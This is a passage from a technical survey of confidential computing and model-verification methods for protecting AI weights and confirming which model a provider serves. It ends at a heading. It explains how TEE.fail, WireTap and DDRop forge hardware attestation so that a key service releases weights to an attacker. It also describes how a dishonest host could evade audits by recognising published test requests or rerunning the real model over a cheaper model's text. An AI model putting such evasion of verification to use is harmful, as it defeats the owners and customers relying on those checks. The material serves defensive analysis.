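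The two reports must describe the same machine. Otherwise an operator could combine a genuine report from one machine's processor with a genuine report from a GPU somewhere else. Intel (2026) notes that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE and recommends checking both reports together. Its verification service, Trust Authority, checks the processor's report, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA and puts both results into one signed token, which can cover up to eight GPUs.

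*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a closer link, in which the virtual machine places the GPU's report inside a free field of the processor's report so that the processor's signature covers both. But the processor signs whatever the virtual machine's software puts in that field, so the link is only as reliable as that software.

The model owner also has to choose where the key service runs. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but the cloud company could bypass the policy, and a criminal who took over the model owner's administrator account could edit it. A service on the model owner's machine avoids these risks, but the owner has to build it, including the code that validates attestations, where mistakes could be serious.

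The remaining option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's advice on protecting weights as effectively requiring this for models that would be especially dangerous if stolen. Running the service there is difficult on some current systems because their TEEs have no permanent storage.

### Cohere's two verification routes

Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, offers a working version called Model Vault Encrypted. Its main purpose is to protect the customer's data, so the customer is the relying party. A proxy program on the customer's side sends a prompt only after it has acceptable evidence about both the processor and the GPU. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* page describes two ways of checking that evidence.

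On AMD processors, the proxy on the customer's side sends the server a nonce, receives the raw evidence, checks it against AMD's certificates and compares the measurements with the approved policy. For the GPU, the proxy gets a signed verdict from NVIDIA's online service.

On Intel processors, an outside service called Intel Trust Authority examines the evidence and issues a token that lasts a few minutes. The proxy then checks that Intel signed the token and that the measurements in it match the policy. RFC 9334 calls this the passport model, because the machine presents a document that someone else issued. It calls the AMD route the background-check model.

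On both routes, the evidence includes the virtual machine's public encryption key, as in Apple's system, and the proxy encrypts each prompt with it.

The AMD route relies on fewer outside verifiers, although the customer depends on NVIDIA either way. On the Intel route, a customer worried about a rogue operator at Trust Authority can ask for proof that the service is running unmodified code. Intel's own TEEs produce that proof, so it protects much better against a rogue operator than against a compromise of Intel's keys.

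Cohere publishes the approved measurements in signed releases. It says the server software is open source and that anyone can rebuild it and get the same measurements, which outsiders cannot do with Apple's system. If so, a customer can trace a measurement back to public source code. Someone still has to review that code, because it handles every prompt unencrypted.

Cohere also says that its repeated checks show the environment's current state, not just its state at deployment. This is too strong, because the measurements of the firmware and kernel date from start-up even when the nonce is new. The page lists the measured components as the firmware, the kernel, the serving software, the rules for what may run, and the GPU's firmware and driver, but not the weights.

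### Putting the weights in the evidence

The usual design leaves the model's weights unmeasured. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that contains no model, so that one approved program can serve many models. The loader's measurement is the same whichever weights it opens, so a user who sees only that measurement cannot tell which model is running. The model owner has some protection, because common encryption methods detect changes to an encrypted file.

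Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, add the missing measurement. Their system lets several people who do not trust one another use a language model on their private data. When it starts, a script inside the TEE hashes the weights and signs the result:

model record = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

For each reply, the script then signs a second record:

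reply record = Sign(Hash(system prompt, input records, model record, reply), nonce)

The input records are signed hashes of the private data. A verifier who knows the hash of the approved weights can check the model record and then check that the reply record refers to it. Because the system prompt is in the hash too, this design would expose a prompt edit that Jin and colleagues' proof of guardrail would miss. If the prompt is private, its owner has to publish its hash beforehand.

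The evidence also covers a filter, a separate model inside the TEE that checks each reply for private information and rewrites the reply if it finds any. The script signs a record of each of these steps, so a verifier could notice if someone had removed the filter.

Duddu and He tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a server with an H100. Hashing the weights took 58 to 65 seconds. If the 8-billion-parameter model uses two bytes per parameter, it takes up 16 GB, and the speed was

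16 GB ÷ 58.4 s ≈ 0.27 GB/s

This is close to what Gan and Ghodsi reported for an ordinary processor, so their method of hashing on the GPU would probably save most of that time.

Signing with hardware attestation added at most 0.18% to the running time. The team also tried using the hardware only once, to attest to a key inside the TEE that then signs all later records, which reduced the added time to 0.014% or less.

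The weakness is that the system hashes the weights only once and uses the same hash for every reply. A reply record therefore shows only that the TEE hashed the committed model at start-up and that the approved script later signed the reply. Duddu and He say the record certifies that the committed model produced the output, but if an intruder changed the weights in memory after start-up, replies would still carry the original hash and a valid signature.

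Repeating the attestation would not necessarily close this gap. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* repeats it about every 72 minutes, which should reveal a GPU that has left confidential mode but would reveal altered weights only if the software hashed them again.

Duddu and He also exclude side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from indirect signs such as timing.

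### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published a draft open standard for owners whose models run on customers' machines. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the company says that the standard protects the model from the customer and that existing products do the reverse.

The Weight Custody Manifest is a file that identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements of the serving software and specifies the evidence a machine must provide. The model's builder and the custodian who operates the key service both sign it. It can also link to a signature in the OpenSSF format. As with any signed file, the key service must know in advance which manifest to expect.

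The release works much like the process above, but the permission expires. The serving software must renew it regularly and, if it cannot, stop serving and erase the key. This limits how long a machine can run on an old approval. It also lets the model owner withdraw permission, at least if the approved software obeys.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's Imran Siddique acknowledges that a program can mark a key as erased without removing it from memory. He also notes that if the approved serving software has a function for exporting the weights, it can still export them after passing attestation.

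Siddique ran the public example twice. The key service released the key when given the approved measurement, and refused with a reason when given a changed one. However, Pogorelec reports that the example runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 tests also uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU's evidence.

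The public tests therefore show that the policy logic works, as Siddique says, but they provide no evidence about the hardware. OPAQUE reports that it completed the exchange on a real H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. To confirm this, an outsider would have to run a separate test on suitable machines.

### How much slower the models run

Published estimates of the slowdown range from about 1% to 40%. The software settings seem to explain much of the difference.

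*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that confidential mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens generated per second, by 4% to 8% on H100s. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger loss on an H100 rented from Google. Confidential mode cut the total output of Mistral-7B from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and that of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 994 to 820.

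Their abstract gives these drops as 17.7% and 21.1%, but the actual drops are 15% and 17%. The larger figures are the extra capacity a company would need to make up the loss. Wang and colleagues sensibly suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity at first. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token, and the larger model reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests.

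Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, looked for the cause on the newer B200. The GPU calculates about as fast in confidential mode as without it. The delay comes mainly from communication. The processor sends the GPU many small commands for every step of generation, and the encrypted connection adds at least 12 microseconds to each. One common serving program sent about 185 commands per step, which adds

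185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Throughput in that test fell by a third.

Most of this loss is avoidable. An operator can bundle the commands into one prerecorded sequence and install patches that let the GPU calculate while data is moving. With well-chosen settings, a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four B200s and about 3% on eight. The loss was bigger on eight because the GPUs also encrypt the data they exchange. It rose to about 14% when replies were short, and the loss in training was 10% to 13%.

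Loading a model also takes much longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured a transfer speed of 3.5 GB per second from the processor to the GPU, compared with 51.6 GB per second normally. At those speeds, 140 GB of weights would take 40 seconds to load instead of about 3. They did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes, and these times would matter to a service that often starts new servers.

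For a large service that processes many requests together, the slowdown is probably small enough to accept. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on an H200, where the slowdown was large for small batches and short prompts but shrank as batches and prompts grew. A company with few users may have a proportionally larger slowdown.

### Updates, trusted code and the chip makers' keys

Software updates change the measurements a verifier should expect. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service explains that the company generates new values with each build of the GPU's driver and firmware. The model owner also has to approve each new version of the virtual machine and then revoke approval of the old ones. If the key service still accepts a retired version with a known flaw, an attacker can start that version and use the flaw to reach the weights.

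A legitimate repair can look like tampering. NVIDIA permanently disables faulty memory channels on some H100-generation GPUs so that customers can keep using the GPUs. This changes the measurements, and some older drivers did not recognize the new values, so attestation failed on sound hardware. A driver update fixed the problem. NVIDIA suggests that customers show its notice about the issue to their security teams to confirm that such failures are not a breach. The notice makes an innocent explanation plausible, but the team should still check that the GPU had the repair.

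An outage can also stop a service from starting. If NVIDIA's verification service is unavailable, Intel issues no token for a combined check. Withholding the token is the safe response, but it makes the model owner's service depend on NVIDIA's.

Everyone has to trust a large amount of code, including the virtual machine's operating system, the GPU driver, the serving program and the libraries they use. A flaw in any of these could let an intruder take over the virtual machine after it has passed attestation, and Gu and colleagues point out that this would also undermine the GPU's protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise removing every component the service does not need.

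Much of NVIDIA's part is closed to outside inspection. Gu and colleagues found that the connection to the GPU's control processor encrypts the contents of commands but exposes most of the information about them. Someone who controlled the host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They also found that the host could still read 1,042 control registers in confidential mode, and no public documentation explains what each one does. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed information.

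Attestation depends on the chip makers' keys. NVIDIA gives each GPU its identity, decides which certificates to revoke, publishes the reference values and usually runs the service that compares the GPU's measurements with them. Intel offers a local verifier, but it still gets its reference values and revocation information from NVIDIA.

The processor's report covers the virtual machine and the GPU's report covers the GPU, so neither company's report can replace the other's. A failure of either company's keys therefore breaks the chain of trust. A key service also cannot distinguish a genuine chip's signature from one an attacker forged with a key extracted from a chip. TEE.fail and related attacks on hardware attestation exploit this weakness.

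## TEE.fail and related attacks on hardware attestation

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses a small device placed between the processor and its memory, so the attacker needs physical access to the server. With WireTap and TEE.fail, the researchers obtained secret keys that let them forge Intel attestation reports.

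The attacks affect several kinds of TEE. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs depend on such virtual machines.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue University | Georgia Tech, Purdue University, van Schaik LLC |
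| Processors | Intel (SGX) and AMD (SEV) | Intel 3rd Gen Xeon (SGX) | Intel 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6 (SGX, TDX); AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Access | Brief contact with the motherboard | Physical access, under 45 minutes | Physical access, about 15 minutes, and control of the operating system |
| Equipment | Under 50 euros | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Result | Access to protected memory | A key that signs false SGX reports | Keys that sign false SGX and TDX reports |

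Battering RAM came from the same team as BadRAM, an earlier attack that Intel and AMD addressed with software fixes. According to KU Leuven, Battering RAM leaves no trace and has no easy fix, because the weakness is in the hardware's design.

TEE.fail matters most for AI services because it works on DDR5, the memory in current servers, and on TDX. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment for such an attack would cost around $170,000. In *Poster*, a summary of their work on TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues say hobbyists could do it with second-hand equipment for less than $1,000.

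TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with every available security update. On AMD processors, it extracted a signing key belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine, but the paper does not report extracting the chip's own attestation key.

Verifiers normally respond to a newly discovered flaw by refusing any machine that lacks the fix. They can't do that here because no fix exists, and Intel's attestation system gave the compromised machines its highest rating, "UpToDate".

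### Why a forged report looks genuine

A small example shows why a verifier cannot tell who used a key. RSA, a well-known signature method, is easy to follow with small numbers (Intel's attestation uses a different method). A signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a report whose hash is 5, the signer raises 5 to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

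5⁷ = 78,125, remainder 14

The signature is 14. The verifier raises it to the third power and again divides by 33:

14³ = 2,744, remainder 5

This matches the report's hash, so the signature is valid. Anyone who knows the secret 7 will get 14, whether they calculate it inside a TEE or on an ordinary laptop.

The verifier can't detect the forgery from the rest of the report either. The forger can include the verifier's nonce, copy the approved measurements from the public list and attach the certificate that Intel issued for the real chip. To show that the measurements could be anything, the TEE.fail team signed a report full of nonsensical ones, and it passed with the "UpToDate" rating, as an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual describes in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

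### Passing NVIDIA's check without a TEE

A server with a confidential GPU presents two attestation reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and presented a GPU report from a different computer as if it came from theirs. Both reports passed verification, although the workload was running without any TEE protection.

They did this with two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running programs inside TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a chat interface for a language model.

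The GPU's report was genuine, so checking NVIDIA's signature more carefully would not have exposed the attack. A verifier relies on the CPU's side of the attestation to confirm that the GPU is in the same machine, and the attackers controlled that side.

As a result, a key service could follow its policy exactly and still send the decryption key for a model's weights to an attacker, who could then copy the weights or run them with altered serving code and no safety filter. A customer who checked the attestation before sending a prompt would see the approved measurements no matter what software produced the answer.

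### One compromised machine, many verifiers

An attacker can use a key from a server they bought, without breaking into a customer's machine, because many verifiers accept any genuine Intel processor running the right software. Anyone who has the key can then sign false reports on any computer, with no further access to the original server.

A forged attestation can do widespread damage on blockchain networks, because many of them let anyone join who presents a valid attestation. The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test version of one such network, Secret Network, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. All the network's validators share one master key, so compromising a single node exposes data that the others are supposed to protect. The company Automata supplies the code that checks attestations on 11 blockchains, and that code accepted a TEE.fail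 forgery in a test.

An attacker still has to get the victim's data to the wrong machine. A dishonest hosting company can do this easily because it runs the network, and others may be able to do it too. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that websites use. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine. Affected products include Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

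### DDRop

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published *DDRop*, which describes another attack on DDR5 servers. They put the cost of the device's parts at $159. The attacker needs one brief visit to install the device and must already control the server's software. The attack affects SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, but the team demonstrated forged attestation only on TDX.

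In DDRop, the attacker starts a virtual machine containing a backdoor and replaces its recorded measurement with that of an approved virtual machine. Intel's hardware then signs the false measurement, so the attacker doesn't need a stolen key. However, the attacker needs the altered server to produce each report, whereas a key stolen with TEE.fail works anywhere.

The team also read the memory of another customer's virtual machine and switched that machine into debug mode. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that these results apply only to TDX's default mode. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, an attacker can still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine in TDX's stronger optional mode.

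### "Out of scope"

Intel published a response, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), on the day the attack was made public. It confirms which processors are affected and states that the work "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on physical attacks of this type. AMD also treats these attacks as out of scope. SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations.

Intel could not fix current processors with an update even if it decided to. It told Chuang and colleagues that microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor, cannot change how the chip encrypts memory.

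The weakness is partly a result of protecting more memory. Intel's older version of SGX for PCs had stronger encryption but covered only 512 megabytes, while the server version covers up to a terabyte. A language model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs about thirty times the old limit. Returning to the old design would therefore not work for AI, and Chuang and colleagues say combining its guarantees with large memory needs more research.

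No hardware fix seems likely soon. In October 2026, Intel announced it would drop SGX after its next generation of server processors, Diamond Rapids, and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. The move is a change of product strategy rather than a fix, since TEE.fail and DDRop both work against TDX.

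The vendors reasonably argue that they designed these TEEs for data centers, where the operator keeps strangers away from the machines. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they do not have to trust the operator, and excluding physical attacks removes much of the protection they expected.

Some people in the industry think that customers expected too much. The Ritual engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that it is a mistake to try to eliminate the need to trust the host. In her view, the purpose is to make it too difficult technically for anyone to compel a cloud company to hand over customers' data.

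### A remote intruder, a technician and a state

The vendors' position is strongest when an intruder works only over the internet and cannot attach a device to the server. TEEs remain a useful defense against stolen administrator passwords and hacked operating systems. However, the intruder could extract the key from a server at home and use it to deceive a verifier elsewhere, such as a key service that accepts any Intel processor. The customer's own server would still be safe.

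A hosting company's technician can reach the machines, and the equipment costs less than many laptops. TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the server's software, which the technician may not have, but two employees working together could have both physical access and software control. Large cloud companies have armed guards, biometric locks and cameras, and the Ritual engineer argues that it would be difficult to bring in equipment, install it on a running server and remove it unnoticed. DDRop weakens that argument because its device is smaller and, unlike the earlier DDR5 equipment, does not slow the memory down.

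Confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from this kind of employee, so this is where the vendors' position falls furthest short of what customers are promised.

A state that owns a data center can spend as long as it wants with the machines, and it employs the guards. Attestation offers very little assurance against such a state if its threat model excludes physical attacks. De Meulemeester and colleagues list supply-chain tampering and legally compelled access among the ways an attacker could reach a server, so a state might not need to own the data center.

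The Ritual engineer goes further and suggests that a government could obtain everything through secret legal demands, by ordering the cloud company to intercept data and the chip maker to hand over its keys. The post cites the more than 11,000 national security letters that the US government issued in 2023. But these letters are demands for records, and the engineer admits to speculating about whether chip makers keep the keys, so the number of letters is weak evidence of how often a government could defeat a TEE.

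### Guards, lists and proof of location

The simplest defense is to use only machines in well-guarded buildings, but a standard TDX report does not show where a machine is. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines. According to the Ritual engineer, someone could run that firmware on a server in a basement and produce a report that looks the same as one from Google's data center.

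Several schemes try to supply the missing information:

- Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves add the cloud company's own signature to the evidence.
- Intel has specified a Platform Ownership Endorsement, with which any hosting company could sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The tools for using it had not been released when the Ritual engineer wrote about it in 2026.
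- In Proof of Cloud, a project supported by several blockchain companies, human witnesses confirm that a particular machine is under a provider's control. More automated versions exist only as specifications.

Chuang and colleagues suggest an even stricter check, in which the verifier accepts only processors on a list. If a company rents 500 servers and its key service accepts only those 500 processors, an attacker can't use a key from a server bought second-hand and would have to gain access to one of the 500.

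These measures restrict which machines an attacker can use, but they do not rule out tampering with a listed machine. A technician who extracted a key from one of the 500 could forge reports that passed the list check and carried the right owner's endorsement. A state could endorse its own servers, show them to witnesses and attach an attack device the next day. Protecting the hardware from its own owner would require further measures, such as the tamper-proof enclosures in the FlexHEG proposal for AI chips.

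Verifiers that check for revocations will reject a stolen key once it has been revoked, but someone must first discover the theft, and a forged report contains no sign of it. Intel's endorsement scheme provides a way to retire old keys without knowing whether they were stolen. Resetting a machine gives it a new identity, so earlier endorsements no longer apply and a report signed under the old identity should fail verification. However, an attacker who still has access to the machine could extract the new key as well.

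Another option is to run the same job with several independent operators and compare the results. One honest operator is enough to reveal a discrepancy, so adding operators makes secret changes harder. But each one is also another place from which someone could steal the data or the weights. For AI models, the comparison would also have to allow for small differences in arithmetic between machines.

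### The cryptography statement of December 2026

An attacker who could calculate a secret key from the public one would not need physical access. In the RSA example, anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the secret 7. Real keys are supposed to make this calculation impossible in practice.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

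It is therefore unknown whether the weaknesses affect the signatures used in attestation. If they could be used to forge these signatures, revoking individual keys would not be enough, because every key of the same type would be at risk. Replacing the signature method could be slow for chips that were given their keys at manufacture, and some of those chips might have to be replaced. If the weaknesses are in something else, such as a message encryption method, attestation signatures might be unaffected.

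Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel's plans for TDX also include post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum cryptography would help against a mathematical weakness in the older methods, but an attacker who can extract a key from a chip can use it regardless of the signature method.

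## Checking from the outside which model a provider serves

Hardware attestation relies on chips that an attacker with the right access can subvert, and customers can only use it if their host offers it. Customers can instead check the service's answers, or ask for a mathematical proof that a particular model produced them.

The problem is easiest to see with open-weight models, because many companies sell access to the same model under the same name. Besides substituting a smaller model, a provider can save money by quantizing the weights, skipping layers or dropping the earlier parts of a conversation, as Song notes in *FlashProve-Next* (2026). A provider can also accidentally make the model worse by setting it up incorrectly.

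### Moonshot's checks of Kimi hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models and sells access to them through its own API. Users of Kimi K2 complained that it called tools less reliably at some hosts than at others. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* describes the public test the company created in response, which sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API.

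One measure is whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as the official one. The score is

similarity = 2 × calls in common ÷ (host's calls + official calls)

Even a perfect copy would not score 100%, because the model chooses its words partly at random. When Moonshot tested its own API repeatedly on the version called K2-0905, the average was 84% and the lowest score was 82.7%. It therefore accepts anything above 80%. The other measure is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. These are some of the results for K2-0905 from 15 November 2025:

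| Host | Tool calls | Similarity | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (official) | 1,274 | – | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | at least 80% | 100% |
| Together | 1,266 | at least 80% | 72% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84% |

Groq's tool calls were all in the correct format, but Groq did not call tools on the right requests often enough to pass. A host can force a model to follow a format as it writes, so a perfect format score is weak evidence that the host is serving the right weights.

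The similarity score can also show what kind of error a host is making. On a later model, K2 Thinking, the host Chutes called tools 3,657 times and the official API called them 1,958 times. Even if Chutes had made all the official calls, its score could not have exceeded 2 × 1,958 ÷ 5,615, or 69.7%. It scored 68.1%, so nearly all of the shortfall came from calling tools too often.

A bad score does not show that anyone changed the weights. Moonshot's API corrects the labels on earlier tool calls before the model sees them, and a host that ran the same weights without this step could get malformed calls. An engineer tried to reproduce Moonshot's results on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, and ended up recommending copies of K2 with updated chat templates (vLLM, *Chasing 100% Accuracy*).

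Moonshot AI also competes with the hosts it tests. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) cites an evaluation by Andon Labs that also found better tool calling on the official API.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of six tests that the company released in April 2026. By then Moonshot had traced many of the odd results to hosts using the wrong sampling settings, so the first test checks those settings, and a host must pass it before taking the others. The rest cover images, tool calls, programming and long mathematics problems. Moonshot included the mathematics test because damage from compression may not appear in short answers. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

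These tests are good at finding careless hosts. Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before customers use them. The tests are less reliable against a dishonest host, because Moonshot has published half of the tool-call requests. A host could recognize those requests and use the full model only for them.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

Moonshot's tool-call test is an example of a more general method. The checker sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a copy of the model known to be genuine, and tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

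Suppose the genuine model answers "yes" to some question 60% of the time and a cheaper substitute 50% of the time. If the checker knows the 60% figure exactly, about 190 answers give an 80% chance of detecting the substitute, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. But if the provider uses the substitute for only one request in five, the overall rate is 58%. The difference is then one-fifth as large, and the checker needs about 4,700 answers, or about 25 times as many.

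Better tests compare whole answers to many prompts, but occasional substitution weakens them in the same way. Song cites an earlier audit in which such tests failed when the provider replaced 20% or fewer of the answers.

The checker also needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison. Anyone can rent GPUs and run an open-weight model, but a closed model is usually available only from its provider. Without a copy, the checker can repeat old prompts to see whether the service has changed, as Dittmar and colleagues tried with Apple's servers, but this can't show whether the provider was serving the wrong model from the beginning.

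### Rerunning requests with the same seed

A more sensitive method is to rerun individual requests on a trusted copy of the model. Its random choice of words depends on a seed, so with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, a rerun should in principle produce the same text.

Two copies of the same model often give different text for the same prompt, because computers round their results and the order of additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. If the machine adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. As with LM-Fix and TrustSeed, the order can vary with the chip and the batch size. The effect is tiny, but when two words are almost tied, it can change which one the software picks. All the text after that word may then be different, so a checker who insisted on identical text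 would reject honest providers.

TOPLOC and DiFR avoid this problem by running the trusted copy on the provider's finished answer instead of having it write its own, which could diverge after one different word. Processing existing text, known as prefill, is also much faster than writing it because the model can handle all the words at once.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks the numbers inside the model. The provider records the largest values from the last layer while the model answers and sends them in a compact form, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. Unlike an ordinary hash, this encoding lets the checker measure how close the provider's numbers are to its own. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even when the provider and the checker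 used different types of GPU.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) offers two checks. One of them, Token-DiFR, examines the words in the provider's answer and needs the seed used to generate random numbers when choosing them. In one common way of choosing words, the software adds a random number to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. Suppose a trusted copy of the model, using the same seed, gets totals of 5.31 for "red", 5.30 for "blue" and 2.10 for "green". If the provider's answer contains "blue" instead of "red", rounding could plausibly explain the difference. If it contains "green", the provider probably used another model or different settings. One word is weak evidence, so the checker combines the evidence from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. A batch of that size usually contains many answers, so a failed check does not show which of them was wrong.

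Activation-DiFR compares compressed activations from inside the model, much as TOPLOC does, and does not need the seed. According to the paper's abstract, two output tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that in more than 99.9% of random pairs of one quantized and one honest sample, the quantized sample looked more suspicious.

A provider could pass a check of internal numbers alone by writing an answer with a cheaper model and then running the real model once over the finished text, which would produce genuine internal numbers. A check with the seed should still expose the substitution, because the cheaper model chose the words. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both checks when the highest confidence is necessary.

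Rerunning is also much better for detecting occasional substitution when the check can judge each answer separately. If a provider replaces 20% of its answers and an auditor reruns 20 chosen at random, the chance that at least one is a replacement is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If the provider replaces only 1%, the auditor needs about 300 reruns for a 95% chance. The provider must send its records before it learns which requests the auditor will pick.

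The main drawback is how much the checker must hold. It needs the weights, enough GPU memory to run them and the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions, and Token-DiFR also needs the seed. A customer of a closed model has none of these except their own part of the prompt. (Auditors can use similar reruns to look for stolen weights hidden in a model's answers.)

### Proving that the committed model produced the answer

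With a cryptographic proof, the checker needs neither the weights nor a GPU:

1. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. It runs the model on a request and returns the answer.
3. It calculates a proof that the committed weights, applied to this request, give this answer.
4. Anyone who has the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof can check that they fit together.

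Checking can be far quicker than running the model, because a random test will expose a wrong calculation. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a provider says that A × B = C, with these rows:

A = (1, 2), (3, 4)
B = (5, 6), (7, 8)
C = (19, 22), (43, 50)

The checker picks two random numbers, say r = (1, 10). Multiplying B by r gives (65, 87), and multiplying A by that result gives (239, 543). Multiplying C by r also gives (239, 543), so C passes. If the provider had changed the 22 in C to 23, multiplying C by r would have given (249, 543), and C would have failed. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing C takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million.

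Modern proof systems extend this idea to the whole chain of calculations. They derive the random numbers from a hash of values the provider has already committed to, so the provider cannot design an error that passes the test. A *zero-knowledge* proof also keeps the weights secret.

Producing the proof is the slow part. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B.

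In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released a much faster prototype, FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists two of the threats FlashProve addresses: a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and an attacker who tampers with the answer on its way to the user. The team tested the prototype on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

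*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores can prove about 110 tokens per second, so a 1,024-token request takes a little over nine seconds. The proof is 18.8 megabytes. Checking it takes longer, 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, but the checker needs only a 6.5-megabyte commitment instead of the weights. The provider takes 39 minutes to prepare that commitment, which then covers about 16 million requests.

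Song reports that FlashProve's proving time is 71 to 93 times the model's prefill time on the same number of GPUs. Prefill is the fastest part of a model's work, so the overhead should be smaller relative to the time needed to generate a long answer. By the measure in *Sable* (2026), which describes a competing system, FlashProve needs 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter per token, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM. Part of this difference is due to FlashProve running on a newer GPU.

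Some schemes need much less computation because they check only part of the calculation. *TensorCommitments* reports adding 0.97% to the provider's time and 0.12% to the checker's for LLaMA2. The provider commits to the model's internal numbers, and the checker asks for proofs about the few layers that most influence the output. These proofs show almost conclusively that the numbers are the ones the provider committed to, but they do not by themselves show that the right model produced them. The chance of catching a wrong answer also depends on which layers the checker selects. The method requires a trusted party to set it up and publish the model, so it is not a suitable replacement for FlashProve when the weights are secret.

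The scheme in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* makes a similar trade. It commits to all the internal numbers for Llama 2 7B in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a small selection of them and the weights that connect them. Its security depends on the assumption that other models' internal numbers can be told apart from the genuine ones.

Even a full proof covers only what its designers included. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge systems prove the model's own calculation but not the results of tools that the provider runs, so a dishonest provider could invent those results. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, July 2026) showed that a valid proof about declared weights does not guarantee that a full-size model did the computation.

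### What FlashProve-Next changes for closed models

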